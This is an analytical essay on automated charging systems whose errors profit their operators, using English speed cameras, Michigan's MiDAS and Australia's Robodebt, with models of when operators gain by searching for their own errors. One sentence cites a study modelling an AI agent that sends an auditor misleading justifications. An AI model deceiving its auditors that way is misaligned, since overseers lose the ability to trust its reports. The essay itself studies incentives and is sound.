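# Automated systems whose errors make money for their operators: who looks for the errors, and how to audit them

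## Automated charges, their errors, and who gains from them

In 2025 a driver in England challenged a speeding charge from a camera on the M5 motorway, and the challenge revealed a fault in how some cameras worked with electronic speed signs. Lightwood, a minister, told Parliament in *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network* that the fault had wrongly triggered cameras about 2,650 times since 2021. Who had a reason to find it during those four years?

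Governments and companies use software to make many small decisions about money. Programs compare claimants' benefit records with payroll data and issue debt notices, issue fines based on photographs of number plates, bill advertisers for clicks, and reject insurance claims. All such systems make mistakes. Some cost the operator money, while others bring it in because somebody pays a fine they do not owe or never receives a benefit they are due. Profitable mistakes probably last longer, since nobody with access to the system loses by them.

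### Who runs the system and who pays

The operator is the agency, city or company that runs an automated system and acts on its outputs. It often buys the system from a vendor, a company that supplies or runs it for a fee. The affected person is whoever bears the result, such as a driver who is fined. An outside auditor checks the system but doesn't work for the operator.

In the English case, several bodies shared the operator's role. National Highways, the government-owned company that manages England's motorways and main A roads, ran the cameras and signs. A supplier handled the transfer of camera data to the police, who pursued the drivers. Ames (2026), in *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence*, names the supplier as Verra Mobility. So a driver who complained to the police was complaining to a body that ran neither the cameras nor the signs.

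According to Tracey Westall's official review, which Ames also quotes, National Highways first knew of a problem in January 2025. The company told the transport department in September. Ministers learned on 13 October that the fault was national, and four days later National Highways had its supplier stop sending the data. Westall's list of what went wrong in between includes wrong assumptions about the problem's cause and scale, and an item headed "Voices not heard".

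Outside auditors differ in how independent they are. The Department for Transport's *Independent review on the National Highways (NH) speeding enforcement issue* sets out the terms for Westall, a non-executive director of the department. She is therefore outside National Highways but not outside the government that owns it. Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, the state's own auditor, is further removed from the police than Westall is from National Highways. It reported that defects in two fixed cameras had invalidated more than 2,700 speeding cases, according to Cunningham (2026), in *C&AG*.

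### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a case that the system wrongly flags or charges, and a false negative is one that it should have flagged but did not. Many of these systems estimate a probability, such as the probability of fraud, and act on a case when the estimate passes a set threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more fraudsters but also flags more innocent people.

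Suppose an agency pays benefits to 100,000 people, of whom 1% commit fraud. Its detector catches 90% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

- Of the 1,000 fraudsters, 900 get a flag and 100 slip through.
- Of the 99,000 honest claimants, 4,950 get a flag as well.
- That makes 5,850 flags in all, and 4,950 divided by 5,850 is about 85%.

So about 85% of the people under accusation are innocent, although the false positive rate is only 5%. The false positive rate divides the false positives by all innocent cases, here 99,000. The share of flags that are wrong divides them by all flagged cases, here 5,850. If *p* is the fraction of claimants who commit fraud, *d* the fraction of fraudsters the detector catches and *f* the false positive rate, then:

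share of flags that are wrong = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*]

In this formula, the share of wrong flags is high mainly because fraud is rare. If 10% of the population committed fraud, the same detector would produce 9,000 true flags and 4,500 false ones, so only a third would be wrong. Michigan's unemployment agency ran an automated fraud system called MiDAS from 2013. Kohl reports in *Automated Stategraft* that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong, a higher share than in the worked example.

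The agency in the example could cite several figures that make the detector look good. The detector gives the right answer for 94,950 of 100,000 people, so a vendor can truthfully call it 95% accurate. The agency could also publish its complaint rate, the share of all decisions that someone contests, which operators often report as if it were the error rate. If one in ten of the wrongly flagged people objects, that makes 495 complaints, or about half a percent of all decisions. Someone who received a flag notice could read both figures without realizing that the notice is probably wrong.

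The English government also chose a denominator. Lightwood compared the 2,650 false activations with about 6 million activations in all, which put the false ones at fewer than 0.1%. Each activation is a flag, so this is the share of flags that are wrong, and it is tiny compared with 85%. Some of the difference is reasonable, because a camera measures speed directly, while a fraud detector infers dishonesty from records. But the 2,650 covers only one known fault. Ames reports that by November 2026 further testing had found a possible second one, also from the 2019 camera upgrade.

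The false activations were spread too thinly for anyone watching a single camera to see a pattern. The government's guidance for drivers, *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly*, puts the same figure at fewer than two a day, and Westall's review counts 154 affected cameras. That works out at about 17 false activations per camera over the whole period, or roughly four a year.

### What makes an error profitable

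A profitable error is one that leaves the operator or its vendor with more money than a correct output would have. The same error can be profitable for one of them and not the other.

The definition compares the system's output with the correct one, so an insurer that wrongly refuses a $300 claim has made a profitable error even though nobody has paid it anything, because it keeps $300 that it owed. "Correct" means correct under the law, contract or published tariff that binds the operator, whatever the software's designers intended. This matters in Michigan, where the vendor maintained, by Kohl's account, that the system was working as the state intended. The gain is measured before anyone finds the error. Refunds and lawsuits can later turn it into a loss, and that prospect may well persuade an operator to look for errors, but the error still counts as profitable.

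The operator's most visible gain is the penalty it collects. Michigan demanded that people it accused of fraud repay their benefits plus a 400% penalty, so a false accusation over $10,000 in benefits produced a bill for $50,000 before interest. Kohl reports that the state's penalty and interest fund grew from $3 million to more than $69 million within about a year after the system started.

Wrongly withheld payments are harder to notice than wrongful charges because the claimant receives neither money nor a bill. Kohl reports that advocates across the United States still see programming faults wrongly disqualify thousands of unemployment claimants. Each fault saves a state fund money, and the saving looks the same as one from a month with fewer eligible claimants.

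Automated systems can also miscount the units they bill. A company that charges by the click, the call or the ticket earns more whenever it counts too many. A single wrong unit may be worth a fraction of a cent, and the total depends on how many there are.

It also matters who receives the money. In Michigan it went into a fund for the programme's own penalties and interest. Greenwood (2024, *Speed Limits*) told Parliament for the government that speeding fines in England go to the Treasury's general account, not to police forces or local authorities. Greenwood (2026, *Speed Limits*) said this was to avoid "creating incentives to collect fines and penalty receipts for the sake of generating revenues". But some of the income from speed awareness courses, which drivers can take instead of a fine, goes back to the police and to Transport for London to help pay for the cameras, according to London's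 Metropolitan Police.

A vendor paid per ticket gains directly from each false ticket, and may keep the fee even if the city later refunds the driver. If a fraud team's annual goal is a number of cases closed, false flags help its manager get a good appraisal, whoever receives the money. That alone does not make the errors profitable under the definition, since an appraisal is not money in the operator's account. But the manager is the person who would have to order a search for the errors, and the appraisal may be a reason not to.

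The opening case is hard to explain by profit, because National Highways did not keep the fines and the fault still lasted more than four years. Perhaps an error can last without making the operator money, as long as someone else bears the loss. If so, errors that don't affect the operator's finances may last nearly as long as errors that make it money, and both may last much longer than errors that cost it money.

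### The same error under different names

Whether a profitable error is a false positive or a false negative depends on what the system flags.

| System | What it flags | Error that brings the operator money | Error that costs the operator money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare fraud detection | Suspected fraudsters | False positive: an honest claimant pays back money and a penalty | False negative: the agency goes on paying a fraudster |
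| Speed enforcement | Vehicles over the limit | False positive: a law-abiding driver pays a fine | False negative: a speeding driver pays nothing |
| Review of health claims | Claims to refuse | False positive: the insurer refuses a valid claim | False negative: the insurer pays an invalid claim |
| Fraud screening of advertisements | Fake clicks | False negative: a fake click stays on the advertiser's bill | False positive: the platform strikes a real click off the bill |

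A flag creates a charge in welfare and traffic enforcement but removes one in advertising, so an ad platform profits from missing fake clicks. An operator that cared only about money would set a low threshold for flagging welfare fraud and a high one for flagging click fraud. A rule such as "keep false positives low" therefore protects benefit claimants but does nothing for advertisers, who need the platform to miss fewer fakes.

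### Fraud, bias and strictness

The closest concept in the existing literature is stategraft. *A Theory of Stategraft* (Atuahene, 2023) defines it as officials taking people's property for the state in violation of the state's own laws or basic human rights. Atuahene coined the word because the usual definitions of corruption require a private gain, so they exclude officials who break the law to fill the public treasury. The paper's main example is property tax in Detroit. Michigan's constitution forbids assessing a home at more than half its market value, yet between 2009 and 2015 the city assessed between 53% and 84% of its residential properties above that limit. The *Detroit News* estimated the resulting overcharge at more than $600 million for 2010 to 2016.

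Atuahene's definition partly overlaps with profitable error because it covers unintentional as well as intentional taking. But it applies only when a state is involved and a law is broken. It excludes an advertising platform's charges for fake clicks, and also a vendor's gain from a false ticket if the money never reaches the treasury.

Because deliberate fraud requires knowledge, a profitable error can become something close to fraud when the operator learns of it and keeps charging, even if the software hasn't changed. Kohl asserts that Michigan knew what its system was doing and let it run. If that is right, the later part of the episode was worse than an error.

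Whether a system's errors are biased against a group is a separate question from whether they make money for its operator. A detector could wrongly flag every group at the same rate and still enrich its operator, while one that missed fraud mostly among the rich would be biased but could lose money. In practice, bias and profit can occur together, because errors against people with little means to object are less likely to draw complaints. Detroit, for example, inflated the assessments of at least 95% of homes in the two cheapest fifths of the market.

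A strict threshold that the operator openly chooses is a separate case. Olly Martins, then the elected police and crime commissioner for Bedfordshire, told a parliamentary committee that strictly enforcing the motorway speed limit could raise £1 million, which he thought was better than losing 25 more officers. Palmers Solicitors' *Who benefits from speeding fines?* records the exchange, along with the government's reply that fines would not go directly to the force. A fine for driving at 71 in a 70 zone is harsh but correct, because the driver is over the limit. The proposal was also public, so people could argue against it.

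The line between an error and a deliberate choice blurs when the system deals in probabilities. An agency that openly demands repayment from anyone with at least a 30% estimated chance of fraud is choosing to accuse many innocent people, and each of these false positives brings in money. But because the agency is open about its policy, nobody has to search for the errors. Anyone who knows the threshold can estimate how many there will be, provided the probabilities are sound.

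### One bug and its mirror image

A company with a million customers could have a fault in its billing software that adds one dollar to every monthly bill, or one that takes a dollar off. Either error would total $1 million a month. Which would someone find first?

If a billing system undercharges a million customers by one dollar a month, the error will probably be found sooner than an equal overcharge. The company bears the whole loss from an undercharge, holds all the records, and stands to recover $1 million a month by fixing the fault. Its finance staff will see receipts fall short of forecast, and a manager will want to know why. An overcharge spreads the loss across a million customers, each of whom sees one bill and loses one dollar, which is not worth ten minutes of checking.

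A reasonable objection is that some customers will notice an overcharge. If a flaw overcharges a million customers and only one in 100,000 notices and complains in a given month, the operator still receives ten complaints. Undercharged customers have no reason to report the error. The discovery probability, meaning the chance that someone outside the operator finds the flaw if the operator does not look, is therefore higher for an overcharge than for an undercharge.

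Whether the fault gets fixed depends on how the operator handles the ten complaints. Refunding each caller a dollar and closing the file is cheap and polite, but the fault continues. Somebody has to notice that the ten complaints have the same cause. This fits what happened at National Highways, which first heard of a problem in January 2025 but took nine months to act on its true size, with prosecutions stopping in October.

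Reconciling the accounts would reveal a $1 million surplus as easily as a $1 million shortfall, and a careful company would investigate both. But a surplus is less likely to prompt an inquiry, because it looks like the result of a good month.

Errors in an operator's favour tend to be found sooner when they are large or frequent. Customers overcharged by $500 a bill would call the same day. In Singapore, cameras that applied a limit 10 km/h too low produced 1,523 wrong tickets in about six weeks, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Traffic Police To Void Demerit Points And Issue Refunds For Speeding Tickets* (2026). That is around 36 a day, compared with fewer than two a day in England, where the fault lasted years. *Over 2,000 Colorado Springs speeders accidentally double-charged due to software update* (Blyn, 2026) reports that police there say they themselves discovered more than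 2,000 wrong citations, which had charged drivers twice after a software update. Duplicates are among the easiest errors to spot, both for the driver who gets two tickets and for the office that sends them. So operators do sometimes catch errors in their own favour, and the prediction that such errors last applies to those that are small, scattered or hard to prove.

### The argument in steps

1. **The operator decides how hard to look for errors in its own system.** It holds the logs, the software and the contract with the vendor. Auditors and courts can force some of this open, usually after something has already gone wrong.

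2. **That effort follows what the operator stands to gain or lose.** An operator looks when it expects the search to be worth more than it costs. Professional pride and legal duty pull the other way at times, and Colorado Springs may be an example. There is also a logical difficulty here: an operator cannot know which way an error runs before finding it, so a general search ought to turn up both sorts. The premise therefore needs something that tilts the search. One possibility is a one-way review, a check that looks only for errors whose correction would bring the operator money. Another is a system whose flags all create charges, where a check of the flags can only ever shrink the income.

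3. **Finding a profitable error costs the operator money.** The income stops and refunds fall due. The cost can far exceed the original gain. If all 2,650 false activations in England had led to the usual £100 fixed penalty, the fines would have come to £265,000. After the discovery the police cancelled tens of thousands of speed awareness courses and dropped thousands of fines and prosecutions, including many that the fault had never touched. The Home Office then withdrew the cameras' type approval, the official certificate for enforcement equipment, which in effect ended their use against speeding drivers, as Jervis (2026), in *154 speed cameras deactivated as drivers are wrongly fined*, explains. National Highways ended its contract with Verra Mobility to use the cameras for enforcement.

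4. **The people harmed lack the information or the means to find the error.** A driver cannot see the timing records of a motorway sign. Michigan sent fraud findings to out-of-date addresses and allowed 30 days to appeal, after which a finding became final even for somebody who had never received it. The M5 driver shows that the premise has exceptions, and one exception was enough to start the unravelling.

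5. **So profitable errors last longer than errors that cost the operator money.** This is a claim about a comparison, and the English fault's four years supply only one side of it. A camera that fails to photograph speeding drivers produces no complaint and no refund, and nobody has published how long faults of that sort go on.

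## When an operator gains from looking for its own errors

Nobody has timed the two kinds of error side by side, but we can work out how much an operator would gain from looking for each. Suppose a flaw in a billing system has brought in wrong charges worth *W*, and the operator suspects that something is off. It can search at a cost of *k*, and if it finds the flaw, it refunds *W*. If it doesn't search, somebody outside finds the flaw with probability *q*, the discovery probability, and the operator then refunds *W* and pays a penalty of *mW*. Assume for now that the flaw exists and that a search would find it.

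### The search condition

- An operator that searches collects *W*, gives it back and pays for the search, so it ends up with a loss of *k*.
- An operator that does not search keeps *W* and pays out, on average, *q*(1 + *m*)*W*.

Searching is the better choice only if −*k* is greater than *W* − *q*(1 + *m*)*W*. Rearranged:

*q*(1 + *m*)*W* > *W* + *k*

The left side is what the operator expects to pay if it waits. The right side is what it pays if it looks, which is the refund plus the cost of the search.

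If the operator only has to give the money back, then *m* = 0 and the condition becomes *qW* > *W* + *k*. No value of *q* satisfies this, because a probability can't exceed 1. Even an operator certain that its errors will be discovered would do better to save the cost of the search and refund the money when somebody complains.

Now put numbers in. The wrong charges come to $1 million, a search costs $50,000, and there is a 5% chance that an outsider finds the flaw. The operator must then expect to pay more than $21 million on discovery, made up of the $1 million refund and a $20 million penalty. The total depends heavily on *q*:

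| Discovery probability | Total the operator must expect to pay on discovery, as a multiple of *W* |
|---|---|
| 1% | 105 |
| 5% | 21 |
| 25% | 4.2 |
| 50% | 2.1 |
| 100% | 1.05 |

Michigan demanded five times the benefits from the people it accused of fraud. If the state had owed the same multiple for its own false accusations, a search on these terms would have saved it money only if the probability of discovery was above 21%.

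The cost of the search hardly matters here, since the multiple at 5% would still be 20 if the search were free. The cost matters more when the operator thinks the search is unlikely to find a flaw, either because there may be none or because the search may miss it. If the chance of finding one is only one in ten, *k* counts tenfold and the multiple rises from 21 to 30.

### The same flaw in the customers' favour

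Suppose instead that the flaw undercharges customers by $1 million in total. A search now recovers *W* and costs *k*, so it is profitable whenever *W* is greater than *k*. The operator faces no penalty, and *q* drops out because customers who pay too little have no reason to report it. If a few honest ones did, the operator would recover some of the money without a search, which would lower the value of searching by a few percent. With the same numbers, the operator spends $50,000 to recover $1 million. It would search for this flaw at almost any price below $1 million, but without a penalty it would not search for the overcharge even if the search were free.

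An operator still can't know in advance whether an error is an overcharge or an undercharge. Say there is a 10% chance that the system contains a $1 million overcharge and a 10% chance that it contains a $1 million undercharge, and the operator would have to refund overcharges but pay no penalty. On average, a general search recovers $100,000 from undercharges, costs $50,000, and leads to $100,000 in refunds, $5,000 of which the operator would have paid anyway. It therefore loses $45,000. A review that looks only for undercharges makes $50,000 on average if it costs the same. An operator that makes this calculation will regularly pay for audits that never find an overcharge, because they look only for undercharges.

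Errors that don't affect the operator's finances, like National Highways' wrong camera activations, fall in between. Correcting them loses no income, so the operator searches if *q* times the penalty exceeds *k*. If *q* is 5% and *k* is $50,000, any penalty above $1 million is enough, compared with $20 million for the profitable error. So the suspicion that neutral errors last about as long as profitable ones holds when there is no penalty, but a moderate penalty should lead operators to find neutral errors sooner.

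### Where the operator sets its threshold

The operator's costs also affect how many errors the system makes in the first place. In machine learning, cost-sensitive classification deals with systems whose two kinds of mistake cost different amounts. The standard rule comes from Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Let *c*_FP be the cost of a false positive and *c*_FN the cost of a false negative, and count correct decisions as costing nothing. If the estimated probability of fraud is *p*, flagging the case costs (1 − *p*)*c*_FP on average and leaving it alone costs *p* × *c*_FN. Flagging is cheaper when *p* exceeds

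*c*_FP / (*c*_FP + *c*_FN)

Suppose a benefits agency loses $1,000 on every fraudster it misses. If a wrong accusation costs the agency $250 in staff time and appeals, it should accuse a claimant when the probability of fraud reaches 20%. If a wrong accusation costs $50, the threshold falls to about 5%, and if it costs nothing, the threshold is zero and the cheapest policy is to accuse everybody. If the agency also had to bear the harm to the wrongly accused claimant, say $4,000, the threshold would be 80%.

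The formula can break down when the cost of a false positive falls below zero. If a false positive brings in more money than a false negative loses, the denominator turns negative and the formula can give an impossible threshold, such as 200%. Elkan's rule therefore requires that a mistake cost more than the matching correct decision, a condition that profitable false positives break by definition. If a false positive costs no more than correctly leaving someone alone, while missing a fraudster still costs money, the optimal policy is to label every case positive.

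Real agencies don't flag everyone, and in the search model too they have a reason not to, because sending a demand to every claimant would push the discovery probability close to 1. In practice, the lower limit on the threshold is probably the point at which complaints start to reveal a pattern.

The operator's own costs can lead it to set a sensible threshold. In Elkan's example of a bank that screens card payments, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and the bank also loses a 2% fee. If stopping a fraud gains the bank $20, it should refuse a $1,000 payment once the chance of fraud passes about 4%. This threshold is low because the bank would lose the whole $1,000 to a fraud, but the costs of refusal keep it above zero. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the formula to staff who watch a computer network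 for attacks, whose employer loses working hours to false alarms. A benefit claimant cannot take her business elsewhere, so an agency that wrongly refuses her may have no equivalent of the bank's $20 cost.

In advertising, the operator has an incentive not to look for its errors, because acting on a suspicion means losing a paying customer. Meta bans advertisers it suspects of fraud only when it is at least 95% certain, a threshold that would make sense for a company if a wrong ban cost it 19 times as much as a missed fraudster.

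### Making the penalty allow for escape

Economists have studied a similar problem in crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) treated an offender as someone who weighs the gain from an offence against the probability of conviction and the size of the punishment. For offenders who are indifferent to risk, only the product of the probability and the punishment matters. A government could therefore halve the chance of conviction, double the fine and spend less on police without changing the number of offences.

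The usual rule sets the fine at the harm divided by the probability of detection. Polinsky and Shavell's *Public Enforcement of Law* (1998) gives the example of $1,000 of harm and a 25% chance of detection, which makes the fine $4,000, and credits the formula to Jeremy Bentham. Their article on civil cases from the same year, *Punitive Damages*, argues that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability.

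Applied to the $1 million overcharge at 5%, the rule gives $20 million. The search condition requires $1 million more, which is *k* divided by *q*. A payment of $20 million removes the expected profit from the flaw, but the operator still gains nothing by spending $50,000 to find it. Unlike a burglar, who knows he is committing burglary, the operator has to pay to learn that it is overcharging anyone. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) models an AI agent that gains by sending an auditor a misleading justification. In that model, the agent does better by reporting honestly when the chance of detection times the sum of the gain and the penalty exceeds the gain, adjusted for the cost of writing each report. That is nearly the search condition, except that the agent, like the burglar, already knows what it is hiding.

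The rule does work if the harm to customers exceeds the operator's takings by more than *k*. If overcharged customers also lose $100,000 worth of time on the phone, the harm is $1.1 million, the payment is $22 million, and the search is worth doing.

Courts and legislatures seldom set penalties this way. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, observes that courts award only compensation in most common-law civil suits, which is the *m* = 0 case. American antitrust law triples the damages regardless of the chance of detection. At three times *W*, the operator in the example would search only if the discovery probability were above 35%.

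Craswell also argues that the full multiplier is almost never necessary, because worse conduct is usually more likely to be punished. A company that behaves a little worse therefore raises both its chance of having to pay and the amount. This helps with large overcharges, which customers notice, but much less with a one-dollar error that nobody checks.

He also makes the more useful point that where the law sets a clear standard and a company can be sure of meeting it, any penalty big enough to make compliance worthwhile is sufficient. A duty to search for errors could be such a standard, provided an outsider can easily check whether the search took place. With refunds only and a 5% discovery probability, the operator in the example gains $1 million on average by not looking, so a certain penalty of a little over $1 million, written into a contract or statute, would have the same effect as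 an uncertain penalty of $20 million. Polinsky and Shavell give a related example of a company that stores chemicals in a substandard tank, with a 10% chance of a $10 million spill. A fine for the spill would have to be $10 million, but a fine for using the tank would have to be only $1 million, which the owner is more likely to be able to pay. Similarly, a small vendor might well be unable to pay 21 times what it overcharged.

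Companies may not respond to large uncertain penalties at all. Viscusi (1998), in *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations*, compared US states with and without punitive damages on accident rates, chemical spills, medical malpractice injuries and other outcomes, and found no significant deterrent effect. The comparison covers physical harm more than billing, and awards as erratic as the ones Viscusi describes are weak evidence of how companies would respond to a predictable penalty. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that raising *m* alone would lead many operators to look for their errors. The effect of a penalty also depends on what managers believe *q* to be. If they have never seen anyone find such a flaw and put the chance at 1% when it is really 5%, they will underestimate the expected penalty by a factor of five, and a penalty that should be ample could look too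 small.

### Reputation, time, conscience and politics

The model so far leaves out most of what a manager would mention if asked why the company checks its bills. Reputation is the obvious omission. Let *R* be the future profit that the operator loses when outsiders expose the flaw. The condition becomes:

*q*[(1 + *m*)*W* + *R*] > *W* + *k*

With no penalty and the same numbers as before, *R* has to exceed $20 million. If the company has a million customers, each worth $100 in future profit, a fifth of them would have to leave over a one-dollar overcharge. That seems unlikely, though it wouldn't be after a $500 overcharge. Reputation strengthens the case for searching only if customers forgive a confession more readily than an exposure. If announcing the error drives away just as many of them, *R* appears on both sides of the comparison and, as with refunds alone, the operator never gains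 from looking. Drivers who lose faith in a traffic camera can't switch to another one. The vendor can lose its contract, as Verra Mobility did, so it may have more at stake than the agency that operates the cameras.

Time helps more. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) models repeated dealings between firms and an inspector. A firm's gain from a violation has the same form as in the search model, minus the discounted value of the future business it loses if an audit catches the violation. That last term is *R* again. Repetition also gives outsiders more chances to find the flaw, and a 5% chance every year adds up to about 40% over ten years. Suppose the flaw brings in *W* each year, the operator decides once, at the start, whether to look, and on discovery it must repay everything it has collected so far plus *m* times that sum. Refunds alone still never make the search worthwhile,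 but the total repayment needed to do so drops from 21 times the overcharges to about 4 times. Almost all of this drop comes from making the refund cover every year since the start. If the operator has to answer only for the latest year, the figure returns to about 20. Managers who care less about costs ten years away than about this year's income will also need a larger penalty.

A manager who would feel bad about keeping the money may order the search even at a loss. In the model, avoiding that discomfort counts as a benefit of looking. An employee whose conscience leads him to leak what he knows raises *q*, and raising *q* from 5% to 25% cuts the required multiple from 21 to 4.2. Leaks are probably the strongest of these forces, but they depend on somebody inside already knowing about the errors, and in experiments people often avoid information that would oblige them to act.

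Elected overseers could strengthen or weaken an operator's incentive to look for its own errors. A minister who dreads a scandal can make exposure worse for the operator, and a legislative committee that orders audits raises the discovery probability. But the same politicians may be counting on the income, in which case *W* is their gain too. A fine on a public agency also comes out of the budget they control, so it may not hurt anyone who could have ordered the search. *Punitive Damages* describes the same problem with companies, whose shareholders and customers often end up paying while the responsible employees do not. Polinsky and Shavell noted in 1998 that the theory had mostly assumed that officials do not act in their own interests.

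### When a search creates evidence

An operator that finds an error can also keep quiet about it. It is then worse off than if it had never looked, because the search leaves reports and emails behind and more people know about the error.

*Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) models when companies gain from checking their own compliance with pollution law. One of the cases behind the model is Coors Brewing Company, which reviewed its operations in Golden, Colorado, and found that spilled beer was giving off illegal ethanol emissions. Coors told the state, which then sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have known about otherwise. In the article's numerical example, the authorities have a 30% chance of catching a company that has investigated itself and a 15% chance of catching one that has not.

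Those two figures open a gap in the search model. Take the $1 million overcharge again.

- An operator that knows about the flaw faces a 30% chance of discovery, so it refunds the money voluntarily if it would otherwise have to pay more than 3.3 times *W*.
- An operator that doesn't know faces a 15% chance and must also pay for the search, so it looks only if it would have to pay more than 7 times *W*.

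Between those two multiples, the operator would admit a flaw it knew about, so it avoids looking for one. At five times *W*, for example, hiding a known flaw costs $1.5 million on average and refunding the money costs $1 million. Leaving the flaw undiscovered costs $750,000 on average, compared with $1,050,000 for finding it and refunding the money.

Many laws punish a knowing violation more heavily than an ignorant one. This gives an operator that knows about an error a stronger reason to refund, but gives one that has not looked no reason to search. It can even discourage searching, because searches are often inconclusive, and an inconclusive search leaves the operator with evidence that it knew something but without a repair. National Highways, for example, misjudged the fault in its system for months. Suppose one search in five ends like this and the operator goes on charging. At five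 times *W*, the extra 15 points of discovery probability add an average of $150,000 to the cost of searching, three times the cost of the search itself. If the law also raised the penalty because the operator knew, the figure would be higher.

There is some evidence that companies reason this way. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002) describe environmental self-audits as cheaper and more effective than inspections by regulators, but say that fear too often deters companies from doing them. Much of the evidence of that fear comes from business lawyers whose clients wanted legal protection for their audits, so the lawyers may have exaggerated it somewhat. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that in cyber insurance, companies bury the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and that insurers and policyholders sometimes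 prefer lawyers to safety engineers.

Pfaff and Sanchirico propose making the fine depend on whether the company looked for its own violations. A company that looked has a 30% chance of being caught, so it would pay the harm divided by 30%, or 3.3 times the harm. One that did not look has a 15% chance, so it would pay 6.7 times the harm. The expected fine is then the same either way. Because regulators can rarely see whether a company has looked, Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest judging by how the violation came to light. In their example, regulators catch 70% of the violators that investigated themselves, among those caught, through a revealing document, against 20% of the others. A fine of 1.33 times the harm when there is such a document, and 8 times when there is not, makes the expected fine equal to the harm in both cases. (The article prints the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but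 the sums only work with one and a third.) An incriminating memo would therefore reduce the fine, which a court may find hard to accept. The regulator would also need a fair idea of how much a search raises the odds of discovery.

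## Welfare debts and savings already in the budget

The search model includes only money the operator has already collected, but governments often budget for money before they collect it. For example, officials might forecast that a new way of checking benefit claims will save $50 million over five years, and ministers might plan other spending around that figure. If somebody then shows that half the debts are false, the agency has to refund the people it wrongly charged, and the government's spending plans are $25 million short.

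The search condition can include this. Let *F* be the loss to the operator if it has to give up false charges that it was expecting to collect. An operator that searches and finds the flaw loses *F* for certain, while one that does not search loses it only if an outsider finds the flaw. The condition becomes:

*q*(1 + *m*)*W* > *W* + *k* + (1 − *q*)*F*

In the earlier example, the overcharge was $1 million, the probability of discovery was 5% and a search cost $50,000. If the operator also expects the same flaw to bring in another $5 million, a search is worth its cost only when the operator expects to pay more than 116 times *W* on discovery, compared with 21 times when *F* was zero.

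Any flaw that still brings in money has an *F*, whether or not anyone has forecast the money. A forecast makes *F* larger, because the minister who loses the money must also announce a shortfall and cut something else to make up for it. Once the money from false debts is part of a target, an official who reports the flaw is also reporting that the agency will miss its target. Failing to catch an overpayment puts the target at risk too, so a forecast gives staff more reason to look for errors that cost the agency money and less reason to look for errors that bring money in.

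### Robodebt: a year's pay spread evenly

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a debt-recovery scheme commonly known as Robodebt. The department paid benefits through its Centrelink offices, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for benefit policy and law. After the scheme collapsed, a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel testimony, reconstructed how it had worked. The law blog barnoldlaw reproduces most of the Commission's overview in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

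Australian employers tell the tax office how much they paid each worker over the year. Robodebt compared these totals with the income people had declared while on benefit, and people had to explain any difference online. Unless the department accepted their explanation, the system divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights of the job. Employers did not have to give exact dates of employment, so the total was often spread over the whole financial year. The system then recalculated each fortnight's benefit as if the person had earned the average.

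Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, loses her job, and spends the other 13 on benefit with no earnings. She declares everything correctly. Suppose also that benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 in a fortnight. (The real rules had more than one rate, but the error works in the same way.)

- Her employer reports A$26,000, which averages out at A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights.
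- The system therefore assumes that she earned A$1,000 in each benefit fortnight, and that her benefit should have been A$450 lower, which is half of A$900.
- Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

Human Services added a 10% penalty, which it called a recovery fee, so her bill would come to A$6,435. Someone who worked six fortnights at the same pay and spent 20 on benefit would get a false debt of about A$3,600, so the largest false debts would go to people who split the year roughly evenly between work and benefit.

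Averaging gives the right answer for somebody who earns the same amount every fortnight. But people tend to claim benefits when they are earning least, so an average that includes their working months is usually too high for the fortnights in which they claimed. The errors therefore mostly favoured the government, and they included debts that people did not owe. The review was also one-way. *Operation Myrtleford*, the report of Australia's federal anti-corruption agency, says the system calculated how much a person's averaged income exceeded the income they had declared. It had no step for finding people who had declared too much and received too little.

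### Moving the burden of proof

Human Services had matched its records against tax data for years before Robodebt, treating a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Each year, compliance officers chose about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, reviewed them and contacted the recipients. If that didn't settle the matter, they made the employer supply details of what it had paid and when. They could raise a debt only after these checks.

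Under Robodebt, the mismatch was enough to raise a debt unless the recipient could disprove it. People had to show what they had earned in particular fortnights up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed down, and some recipients were too embarrassed to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits. Human Services left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters so that people would have to reply online.

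Many people never saw the letters, because the department used the addresses on its files and people who had stopped claiming years before had often moved. Others logged on and confirmed their employer's name and their total for the year, both of which were correct. Nobody had warned them that the system would then average that total. By 27 January 2017, according to the department's own figures, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online process, had a debt based on averaging.

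Averaging also conflicted with the law. Australia's Social Security Act bases benefit on what a person actually earns in each fortnight, so that somebody with no work this fortnight gets help whatever they earned earlier.

### The A$1.7 billion

In its May 2015 budget, the government announced a package of welfare checks that would save A$1.7 billion over five years. Most of this was to come from the measure that became Robodebt. Officials planned to review 866,857 mismatches from three past financial years and forecast gross savings of A$1.1 billion from them, or about A$1,270 a file. At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, the reviews would have taken 43 years, so the forecast depended on doing almost all of them without staff. With no staff to ask employers for payslips, officials could calculate most of the debts only by averaging, and most of the A$1.1 billion therefore depended on it.

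The forecast was poor because it treated hundreds of thousands of mismatches as hundreds of thousands of debts. A mismatch is not necessarily an overpayment, and the 20,000 files that staff already reviewed each year probably contained most of the overpaid money. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends that both departments document the data and assumptions behind such forecasts and give them to the finance department, which could then test them.

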